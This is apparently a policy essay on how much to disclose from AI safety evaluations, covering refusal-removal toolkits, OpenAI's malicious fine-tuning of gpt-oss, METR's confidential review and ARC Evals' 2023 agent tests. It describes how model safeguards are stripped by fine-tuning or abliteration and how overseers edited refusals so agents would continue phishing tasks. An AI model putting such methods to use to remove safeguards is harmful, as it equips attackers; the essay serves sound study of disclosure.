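Withholding the answers keeps them from people who only read the dataset, but anyone who runs the toolkit can put the same questions to a model that no longer refuses. The model's answers may be wrong, which is some protection, but this will weaken as models improve. The two-sentence impact statement does not discuss misuse of the removal code.

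### The case for a shared test

Dombrowski and colleagues built the toolkit because developers of open-weight models seemed to be testing for dangerous capabilities without first removing refusals. They found no sign in the public documents they reviewed that Meta or Alibaba had taken this step, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations at all.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the post announcing the release, adds that a common test could inform decisions about open release and regulation. It compares the test to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems that encouraged researchers to develop better defences. When each team chooses its own attack, it is hard to tell whether one defence is stronger than another or merely faced an easier test.

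*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in research on tamper-resistant models, which are meant to keep their safeguards when someone changes their weights. Researchers proposing defences often claimed that these could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to a review cited in the paper, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

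The *TamperBench* team, which includes FAR.AI researchers, released a larger toolkit with nine ways of altering a model. They applied it to 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while reducing general knowledge scores by no more than 10%. The 10% limit rules out attacks that make a model comply with every request but destroy the knowledge that would make its answers useful.

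The shared test also revealed a loss of general knowledge that a defence's own evaluation might miss. One defended model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge before anyone attacked it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also used the toolkit to adjust a defence, and cut the harmfulness score after a deliberately weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. The adjusted defences still failed against the full attack. So far, the toolkits have been much better at showing that defences fail than at producing ones that work, but knowing which defences fail helps developers decide whether to release weights.

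Calls have grown for developers to test models against tampering before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article about terrorist misuse of AI, recommends that developers test how well a model resists refusal removal before they publish its weights.

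Neither recommendation requires the test code to be public. A company that can train a leading model can also write its own code for altering one, and a regulator could obtain a toolkit privately. Public code mainly helps academics, small developers and independent auditors, who may lack the engineers to write their own and would have to apply for access if the code were restricted. These groups are also the most likely to contradict a developer's claims, so a restricted scheme would lose much of its value if developers chose who received the code.

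The FAR.AI paper also defends the release on the grounds that it only collected known methods. Arditi and colleagues' code and Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning procedure were already public. But the paper also names Lermen and colleagues as a source of its methods, and the toolkit supplied a working substitute for the data and procedure that Lermen and colleagues had withheld. This substitute was probably of little use to a skilled attacker by 2025, but "already known" describes the techniques better than a package that runs them from start to finish.

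### How much skill the code replaces

Packaged code automates most of the steps that readers of a written description would have to carry out themselves. Both research toolkits also search automatically for effective settings, which would otherwise take experience or a lot of trial and error to find. The main objection to releasing them is therefore that they let many people remove refusals who could not have done so from a paper.

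The best evidence for this objection comes from the hobbyists' automated tool. 10a Labs counted the altered models uploaded to Hugging Face, leaving out repackaged copies. People uploaded about 89 a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. In its first month, the tool accounted for 132 uploads, more than half of that month's total.

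The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, far more than the earlier average. The tool would then explain about 180 of the 250 extra models a month, or more if some users did not mention it. Some of its users could also have altered models another way. Even so, the figures strongly suggest that easier software brought in new people.

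But the figures are for a tool built for convenience rather than research, and they do not measure how many people used the FAR.AI code to make a model public. They show what can happen when someone makes a published technique easy to use. Arditi and colleagues' code was available for about 17 months before someone did so, which suggests that research code still left a good deal of work to do.

One reply to the objection is that an unskilled attacker does not need removal code, because other people have already altered the models. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. Deleting an original does little, because the copies remain on other accounts and websites. Growth in applications built on such models began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, and 10a Labs attributes the acceleration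 to easier downloading. On this evidence, the number of people who use altered models depends more on distribution than on how many people can make them.

This is a good answer for small and popular models, which hobbyists will alter whatever researchers publish. It is weaker for a new model in its first days, before anyone has made an altered copy. CTC Sentinel reports that large open-weight systems have lost their safeguards within days of release, and general-purpose code could shorten that period further. Very large models also require expensive hardware, which limits who can use the code, though someone with the hardware could share the altered model or sell access to it.

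It is also unclear how much harm altered models cause. 10a Labs identified 1,643 public applications that used such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model made these classifications in a single pass, and the researchers did not check them against human judgement. A malicious design also does not show that anyone used the application successfully, or that an ordinary model would have worked less well.

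The strongest argument against releasing general-purpose code comes from FAR.AI's own results. If the safety gap widens as models become more capable, an unchanged toolkit becomes more dangerous over time. In July 2025 the researchers could reasonably judge that a more compliant Llama 3 would add little danger. They could not judge this for models that other companies would release in 2027, and they cannot withdraw copies of the code that people have already downloaded. The code may need updating for new model designs, which delays the problem, but the researchers invited outside contributors to make those updates.

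A team could compromise by publishing its tests and results but giving the removal code only to vetted users. Outsiders could then see how the team measured compliance and apply the same tests to models they had altered themselves. But they could not check whether the team had tried hard enough to remove refusals, which is one of the main things a sceptical reader would want to know.

### Disclosure in 2026

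Evaluations from 2026 differ widely in what they make public. *TamperBench* published its attacks, defences and tests together. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a nickname for Arditi and colleagues' technique) compared refusal removal on recent open-weight models and their predecessors. It found that removal was not becoming uniformly harder. The paper describes its evaluation in unusually exact detail, including the versions of the five programs that scored answers from 74 models. Those details allow another team to check the scores and are much less useful to an attacker than details of the removal itself.

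Readers can learn a lot from other evaluations' costs and outcomes alone. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondary account by Nexairi Mentis, says that researchers who tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 removed its refusals for less than $500 of computing. This is far more than the few dollars reported for Llama 3 in 2024, but Kimi K2.5 is many times larger. A policymaker can conclude from the price that size alone is not a safeguard, without knowing the procedure.

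The *Guardrails Under Test* pilot put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, two of which had had their safety training removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, whereas the 27 models together refused 57% outright. The article warns that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and often makes them perform worse, so a high compliance rate does not show that the answers were good.

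*FUSE*, which did not aim to remove refusals, published overall statistics, removed usable details from the transcripts it printed, and kept the raw answers and test questions for vetted users. The FAR.AI and *TamperBench* teams, by contrast, released code that removes refusals. A leaked transcript might help with one attack, while removal code can help a user get answers to any number of questions. If only one of them can be restricted, it should usually be the code, unless a transcript contains something exceptionally dangerous.

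Some recent models have almost no refusals to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on cybersecurity work divided into 1,290 stages. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, or to demonstrate that one was possible. Among the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused only five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined another open-weight model in July 2026 and, according to CTC Sentinel, found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Keeping removal methods secret would not protect against someone using these open-weight models for the same tasks.

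Some developers train open-weight models to refuse more often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's 501-billion-parameter model, as released, declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Code that removes refusals is more useful to an attacker on a model like this than on GLM 5.3, so the developers who put the most work into refusals have the most to lose when such code is published. They also have the most reason to run it themselves before releasing a model.

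## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: an outline published, the model withheld

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had trained both to refuse harmful requests and expected that some people would undo this training. Before the release, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals themselves, then trained it to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks related to severe harm. They published an account of this work on the day of the release but kept the altered models private.

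Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this process malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Like FAR.AI's researchers, they object to testing only the version a developer releases. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss could become compared with models already available, how much its scores would rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily someone else could do the same after release.

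OpenAI judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It had judged an earlier closed model, o3, to be below that level, so the researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. If the altered model scored lower, it was presumably below High as well.

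### The assumed attacker

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. The attacker had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is far larger than the one in the Llama experiments, where Palisade removed refusals for less than $200. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, so the assumed budget was of the same order as the computing cost of the original training run.

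Wallace and colleagues tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. One, refusal removal, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever a scoring rule rewards. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its score on a test of advanced science questions.

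The other kind was capability fine-tuning in a dangerous field. For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles that usually require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text.

### Biology improved, hacking barely did

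The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Most of the other biology tests used harmless stand-in questions that the original model answered, so removing refusals changed those scores less. The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training aimed at that weakness.

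The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down, and scored lower than o3 on the other in-house biology tests. In the model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, o3 scored higher on the tacit knowledge test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

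On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools. The comparison therefore exaggerated the lead of gpt-oss by understating what an attacker could get from the others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

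This conclusion depended partly on what other companies released that summer. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the process, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each judged acceptable because it is only a small step beyond the models already available, could gradually bring open-weight models to the High level. They recommend that developers also consider the total risk.

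The training made little difference to hacking ability. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the altered model still scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity test, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much, because the altered model went without it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

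Even after this much work, these scores may underestimate the worst case, so a low score does not set a firm upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The researchers acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that a better scaffold might have raised the scores. They also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on.

### How much the published outline gives away

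In a short paragraph on disclosure, the study acknowledges that describing the procedure could inform adversaries, but argues that the benefits of transparency are greater because the authors "only share high-level details", such as reinforcement learning to remove refusals and reinforcement learning with browsing. It also states that the authors are not releasing the altered weights.

On the five-level scale of disclosure, the study clearly reports that the elicitation worked and what kind of method it used. Some parts also give some of the detail needed for a recipe, but others do not, so the level of disclosure has to be judged separately for each part.

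| Part of the work | What the study discloses | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | The kind of training and the resulting refusal rate | Suitable software, data and settings, or one of the methods that other researchers had already published |
| Web browsing | That browsing contributed to the biology gains | Little for basic use, since the released model could already browse |
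| Specialist biology training | The general make-up of the data, including some public sources | OpenAI's private data, or the expertise to create something similar |
| Cybersecurity training | The type and number of challenges, and several techniques that added little | Similar challenges and training software, for a very small gain |
| Altered models | Test scores | The weights |

The outline of refusal removal gave attackers very little, because complete procedures and working code for other open-weight models were already public. OpenAI's version may have preserved the model's reasoning better, but it ran on the private software the company uses to train its reasoning models. A reader who learned that reinforcement learning worked well would still have needed comparable software that could train a 117-billion-parameter model.

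"High-level" describes the biology section less well, because the study gives enough detail about the data for a competent reader to find some of it and to see what sort of material the researchers thought was missing. It doesn't supply the private collections, some of which OpenAI built with outside specialists. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. By Shevlane and colleagues' test of how much expertise and effort a technique took, the data was the part most worth protecting.

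However, the researchers attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. An outsider could remove refusals by other means, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss with basic software for running a browser. A capable attacker could therefore probably have got much of the improvement on these tests without the private data. The data might matter more for a stronger model, or for real laboratory work that the tests measure poorly.

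The study also reports what failed. In cybersecurity, three additional approaches each improved results by at most four percentage points, and the researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Other scientists need this information to judge whether the researchers tried hard enough. It could also save an attacker some wasted effort, but a list of failed techniques is much less useful to an attacker than a technique that works.

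The study's most surprising omission is the amount OpenAI spent. It gives the budget of an imagined attacker instead, and the model card leaves cost estimates for later. Policymakers therefore cannot tell whether the biology result would take $20,000 or $5 million to reproduce. Palisade's researchers made the opposite choice with Llama 2, publishing the price and withholding the method. A price helps an attacker plan, but OpenAI had already said it considered a seven-figure attack realistic.

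Withholding the weights is easier to defend, because OpenAI could not have recalled them after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that taking a model down from websites can be a significant barrier for many casual users, but that motivated people can still find a copy. Releasing the altered gpt-oss would have given such people the results of OpenAI's training even if they lacked its software, data or budget.

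If OpenAI's results are right, releasing the altered model would have added only a little to the danger from models that were already public. That weakens the case for secrecy, but some case remains because OpenAI describes its estimates as noisy and could not reverse a release. In the long run, the training procedure may be more worth protecting than the weights. The altered gpt-oss weights will matter less as better models appear, but a good training procedure, like FAR.AI's removal code, may work on those models too.

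### METR's confidential review

Before release, OpenAI sought outside reviews of the method from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an academic who had worked on fine-tuning attacks against GPT-4. It gave them an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and held a one-hour question session. Private review of this kind is an alternative to publishing the details, since the reviewers could criticise them without making them available to attackers.

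METR published its account of the review in October 2025. When the review began, METR received the draft study, transcripts of tests, and a detailed description of the data and training tasks. Both the draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the company had first tried the procedure. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, drawing on the advice it had received. METR later read the published study, but its account doesn't mention seeing transcripts from the altered gpt-oss.

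OpenAI also kept the task narrow. Reviewers could recommend better elicitation or additional tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess all of the model's capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then releases the weights for others to build on.

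METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The model o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a higher score there might have moved a model into the High category. Reviewers pressed OpenAI to check the test and to train gpt-oss on more material like it. OpenAI fixed faults in an earlier version of the test that had inflated models' scores, reran the models, and added relevant training data.

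This is the strongest evidence for confidential review. The reviewers could change the experiment before OpenAI made an irreversible decision, whereas criticism of a published paper can improve only later experiments. They also improved the elicitation, which mattered most to the result. If the altered model had failed ProtocolQA without any training on similar tasks, a sceptic could reasonably have blamed weak elicitation.

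The accounts differ on how much advice OpenAI took. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. According to the model card, which gives only combined figures for the three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. The difference between 8 and 9 may come from how each side counted partly adopted advice.

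A more serious disagreement concerns the threshold for High capability. METR had asked OpenAI to set out clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and to justify them. The model card lists this among the recommendations OpenAI implemented. METR considers it only partially addressed, because OpenAI published neither clear criteria nor a justification and described its decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

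This leaves a gap in the study's main argument. The researchers conclude that the altered gpt-oss is below High partly because it scores below o3, which OpenAI had also placed below High. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI required a model to outscore the experts on all four tests to count as High. If it did, both classifications make sense, but if three were enough, o3 itself may have qualified as High.

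Fear of misuse is a poor reason to keep the threshold secret, because knowing the score at which OpenAI would call a model dangerous does not help anyone reach that score. A practical difficulty is that a fixed threshold may need revision when better tests appear. METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

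METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, under the nondisclosure agreement that covered its review. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but states that it did not change its conclusions. The passage compared the published study with the earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI had responded to the recommendation about criteria. OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential.

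A company may have good reasons to keep drafts private, and people write more freely when they know nobody will quote what they cut. But the deleted passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. Readers know that METR thought the comparison was worth making, but not what it found. METR's openness about the deletion limits the damage, because a reviewer who had to hide the edit too would be much less credible.

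Confidential review can therefore replace publication for some purposes. Third-party attestation, which some reporting standards accept for sensitive details, relies on the same idea. Confidential review works best when the reviewer can see the sensitive material, describe any disagreement publicly and publish without the developer's approval. METR could see the material and largely describe its disagreements, but it could not publish without OpenAI's approval. Even without approval rights, a developer could check a post for hazardous details if the agreement specified what it could remove.

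### What outsiders can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can download gpt-oss, measure how often it refuses, and run the public versions of the tests. Another team can try its own malicious fine-tuning without OpenAI's data or software. If the team produces a model that does much better than OpenAI's, it will have shown that OpenAI underestimated the worst case.

If an outside team got a worse result than OpenAI, it would be hard to interpret. The team might have used poorer data, made a mistake in training or stopped too early, and without OpenAI's recipe it couldn't tell which. Outsiders can therefore prove that OpenAI's estimate is too low, but it is much harder for them to confirm it. This is hardest for small teams, which can't afford anything close to a seven-figure computing budget.

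Outside researchers also lack some of the tests and models needed to repeat OpenAI's measurements. According to the model card, OpenAI had not published the tacit knowledge test. Withholding it helps keep the answers out of training data but stops others from repeating the measurement. For biology, OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 that the public cannot use. SecureBio partly fills this gap because it evaluated the altered gpt-oss model directly, whereas METR reviewed the method. SecureBio found that the altered model usually did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 and was less reliable than o3, which broadly agrees with OpenAI's results.

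Peer reviewers also checked the study, which ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for 2026. Acceptance does not mean that anyone repeated the training, and reviewers cannot verify a private model's scores by reading the paper.

The conclusion of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also changed. The August 2025 abstract stated that the findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, while the conference abstract states that they led the authors to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The new wording is more useful to outsiders, because they can test a claim about added harm against other open models, while only OpenAI knows what influenced its decision. But the evidence alone doesn't support so broad a claim. The experiments measured scores on biology and hacking tests, and harm also depends on factors such as how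 many people use a model and whether they can carry out the physical steps.

### Refusal removal within two weeks

OpenAI published its study on the same day as the gpt-oss weights, so outsiders never had the weights without the outline. One early case still gives some idea of how much they depended on the outline.

Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a version of gpt-oss-20b with much of its safety training undone. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that the training took four days on eight GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, those 768 GPU-hours would cost about $2,300, less than 0.25% of the smallest seven-figure budget. The altered model would give instructions that the original refused to give, including for building a weapon.

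Morris wanted to create something close to a base model, not a tool for attackers. A base model is one that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse requests. Researchers use base models to study what a system has memorised and how later training changes it. Morris did not fully remove the effects of that later training, and the model sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant when a user addressed it as one. It also did somewhat worse on reasoning tasks.

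Morris used a small LoRA add-on, the same family of technique that Palisade had named in 2023, whereas OpenAI had used reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat, he first tried clever prompts without success and changed his approach after talking to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company. Nothing in that account suggests he needed the malicious fine-tuning study. He did need skill, because the public training software crashed often and he had to write his own code to get around its limits. A novice could not have repeated this in August 2025 from a one-paragraph description.

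Morris then shared both his method and the finished model, so other people no longer needed that skill. Despite its caution, OpenAI could not prevent this, because it had released the original model under a licence that let anyone modify and redistribute it.

Some observers had expected the safeguards to fail even sooner. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi asked rhetorically whether anyone could seriously expect the safety work to survive two days of effort by internet users. The Morris case is evidence for the more cautious claim that a skilled person with a few thousand dollars could undo much of the smaller model's safety training within two weeks.

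It is only one case, and it involves the smaller model. The larger model's size may have discouraged hobbyists. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-20b can run on a system with 16 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models it surveyed had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards and laptops. But an attacker with the resources that OpenAI assumed could easily obtain an 80-gigabyte GPU.

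Removing refusals has also become easier since then, partly because of the one-command tool of November 2025. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered with the technique that Arditi and colleagues introduced, up from about 600 in 2024. Keeping OpenAI's removal method secret does little to protect gpt-oss when so many substitutes exist.

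The case is much less informative about the rest of the study. Morris did not train his model in biology or hacking, and VentureBeat reports no test of whether its answers to dangerous questions were correct. He showed that outsiders could quickly make a model more willing to answer, but not that they could match OpenAI's biology scores. If withholding the model protected anything, it protected the specialist data and the weights trained on it, which an outsider could not replace just by removing refusals.

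## ARC Evals and METR: from undisclosed agents to published ones

Two years before METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it had to decide how much to reveal about its own methods. It was then called ARC Evals and was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. Its first public report described tests of AI agents, which are language models run by a scaffold that lets them act in steps, but left out much of what a reader would need to rebuild those agents. The team's stated reasons were more about the risk of speeding up the development of AI agents in general than about the risk of giving criminals a tool. Within eight months, the team was providing basic agents for other evaluators to use and had published a long list of ways agents fail.

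### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In August 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which measured progress towards an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, because the authors wanted it to cover cases in which someone had already leaked or stolen the weights and might also have fine-tuned the model.

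The team built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one version of Anthropic's Claude. The simplest agent could reason in writing and run commands on a computer. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of a job to fresh copies of the model. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a student's university login with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and a human overseer intercepted any emails and simulated the replies.

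The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing attempt that took more than a hundred actions, an agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. ARC Evals concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. It warned that the same models might do much better with fine-tuning or a better scaffold, so the results set no upper limit on the risk.

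GPT-4 and Claude refused some of the tasks. ARC Evals wanted to know what the agents could do, whether or not they were inclined to do it, so an overseer edited the model's text after a refusal to make it continue. This got past the refusal in that run without changing the model. The phishing attempt needed ten edits, covering about 6% of the agent's actions.

### What the first report left out

Kinniment and colleagues described the general design of the agents and linked to full task specifications. They also narrated two of the 48 runs, listed a couple of small corrections to the scaffold, and printed examples of how overseers dealt with refusals. They withheld the agents' code, the complete transcripts and a more detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. For each task, they reported how many of the four agents succeeded but not which ones.

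ARC Evals explained its decision in a separate note, *Managing risks of our own work*. The team had some evidence that describing an evaluation can prompt other people to build agents. OpenAI had summarised the team's earlier tests in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks. The creator of Auto-GPT, a popular early agent program, told the team that this summary had inspired him. ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built something similar anyway. Other developers had independently created LangChain, a tool for building such programs, before the team published anything.

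According to the note, ARC Evals also withheld material even though its best guess was that a fuller report would reduce risk overall and do relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities. It guessed that most stakeholders would approve. But some people who reviewed a draft for risks had "significant concerns", and the staff disagreed among themselves. The team decided to err on the side of caution because there was no consensus and its own analysis was at an early stage.

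A good argument for deferring to worried reviewers is that a team can publish later but cannot take a publication back. If every group with sensitive information relied only on its own judgement, the most optimistic group would decide for everyone. But deferring gives the most cautious reviewers something close to a veto. ARC Evals did not say what the reviewers' concerns were, so outsiders could not answer them or judge whether they applied to the transcripts, the code or the discussion of weaknesses.

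Withholding the code did not stop an outsider from building a comparable agent. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an agent that its author wrote soon after the report came out, using GPT-4 and ordinary tools for controlling a web browser. The agent ran on a laptop, completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which theirs had not managed to do. In a comment on the post, the author estimated having spent two to three hours improving the prompt.

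The reproduction had some limits. The author reworded one task after the agent refused it, skipped the three tasks that seemed hardest, and could not match one ARC Evals agent's partial success at setting up another language model on a rented server. Still, a programmer with only the redacted report could match nearly everything the undisclosed agents had done. This fits ARC Evals' description of its agents as the product of moderate effort and publicly known techniques. The experiment does not show whether the unpublished discussion of weaknesses would have helped someone build a much better agent.

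### Helping attackers and helping competitors

A criminal reading a report like this one would want one capability to work well enough for a particular crime, while a rival AI company would want general improvements to its products, such as an agent that recovers from its own mistakes. The company may have no harmful purpose, but it might still do harm through acceleration, in which AI systems become more capable sooner and researchers and governments have less time to prepare. A single publication probably contributes very little to acceleration, and its contribution is almost impossible to measure.

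An author should therefore withhold different details depending on whether the goal is to avoid misuse or acceleration. A way around refusals is useful to an attacker but almost no use to a company that trains its own models, because the company can make a version that does not refuse. A careful list of an agent's mistakes is more useful to the company, which has the staff and computing power to fix them. ARC Evals printed examples of its refusal edits and withheld its detailed account of the agents' weaknesses, which makes more sense as a precaution against acceleration than against misuse. Some details help both kinds of reader, since a more reliable web browsing tool could improve a commercial assistant or a phishing operation.

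Limited sharing also protects against misuse by criminals better than it protects against acceleration. ARC Evals invited AI safety researchers to request unpublished material and planned to give some of it to AI developers and policymakers. This would keep the material from most criminals but give it to the organisations best able to build stronger agents. ARC Evals already had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems. Both companies had good reason to see the details because they needed to test their own models, but sharing with them did little to prevent acceleration.

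The two harms also last for different lengths of time. A method for altering an open-weight model keeps working on downloaded copies, but a published trick that improves agents can speed up a company's work only until the company would have found it, or something better, on its own. In a fast-moving field, that may take a few months. Delaying publication therefore does more to limit acceleration than to limit the misuse of open-weight models.

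### Christiano's argument for publishing more

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the 2023 report, argued for openness in an essay that ARC Evals recommended to its readers. He wrote it at the team's request but spoke only for himself, and he did not consider the argument complete. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and observations about what agents do well and badly. He also thought they could share small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

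Christiano mainly argued that information about capabilities improves safety more than it speeds up progress. A company that underestimates its model may guard the weights too loosely or trust precautions that the model can get around. Governments are also more likely to act when they understand what AI systems can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent", and he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Neither estimate comes from data, and he called the second a wild guess and said the first kind of effect was hard to quantify.

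He thought the harm was small for three reasons. The people most eager to build more powerful AI already worked with these models every day, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. Those people were also beginning to run short of computing power and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would not quickly relieve these shortages. Finally, he attributed recent progress mainly to larger and more efficient models, and building them did not depend much on knowing in detail what earlier models could do.

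The argument also concerns what Christiano called an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents. If agent design remained neglected, a modest investment later could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Making some of the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later, when systems would be more dangerous.

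Christiano gave rough numbers for this idea. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that for technical safety work, an extra day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, and he believed that for government policy it was worth considerably more than double. For technical work, then, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. He was open to estimates of the later slowdown from zero, which would make the early speed-up a pure loss, to 0.9 days, which would be worth 1.8 of today's days. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the later slowdown and the relative value of later time, and nobody has measured either.

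Because of this uncertainty, Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately speeding up agents as a safety strategy. He used the overhang only as a reason to think the side effects of publication were less serious. He thought his conclusion about sharing would hold even if readers rejected this part of the argument.

Christiano's most checkable claim is that several people independently came up with chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model. He thought it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Shevlane and colleagues emphasised that many months passed before researchers showed how much the technique could improve GPT-3. Both accounts can be right, since proving that a technique is valuable takes longer than thinking of it. But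 if Christiano's history is correct, that delay is poor evidence that the idea was hard to find.

He said in a footnote that he was mainly concerned with AI systems taking power from people. The five-to-ten estimate compares the value of better understanding with the harm of faster progress. It excludes the harm from a criminal who uses a published method, so an evaluator cannot use the estimate to justify releasing a working phishing agent or a procedure for removing refusals.

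### Objections to sharing more

Christiano's view that better agents might be good for safety drew the most detailed criticism. He expected agents to divide their work into steps that people could read and check, which would make them easier to supervise than a single larger model with the same ability. One commenter replied that the quickest route to capable agents would probably be reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, and that the resulting systems would be hard to audit. Publishing research on agents might then speed up the development of these less transparent systems too. The commenter still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

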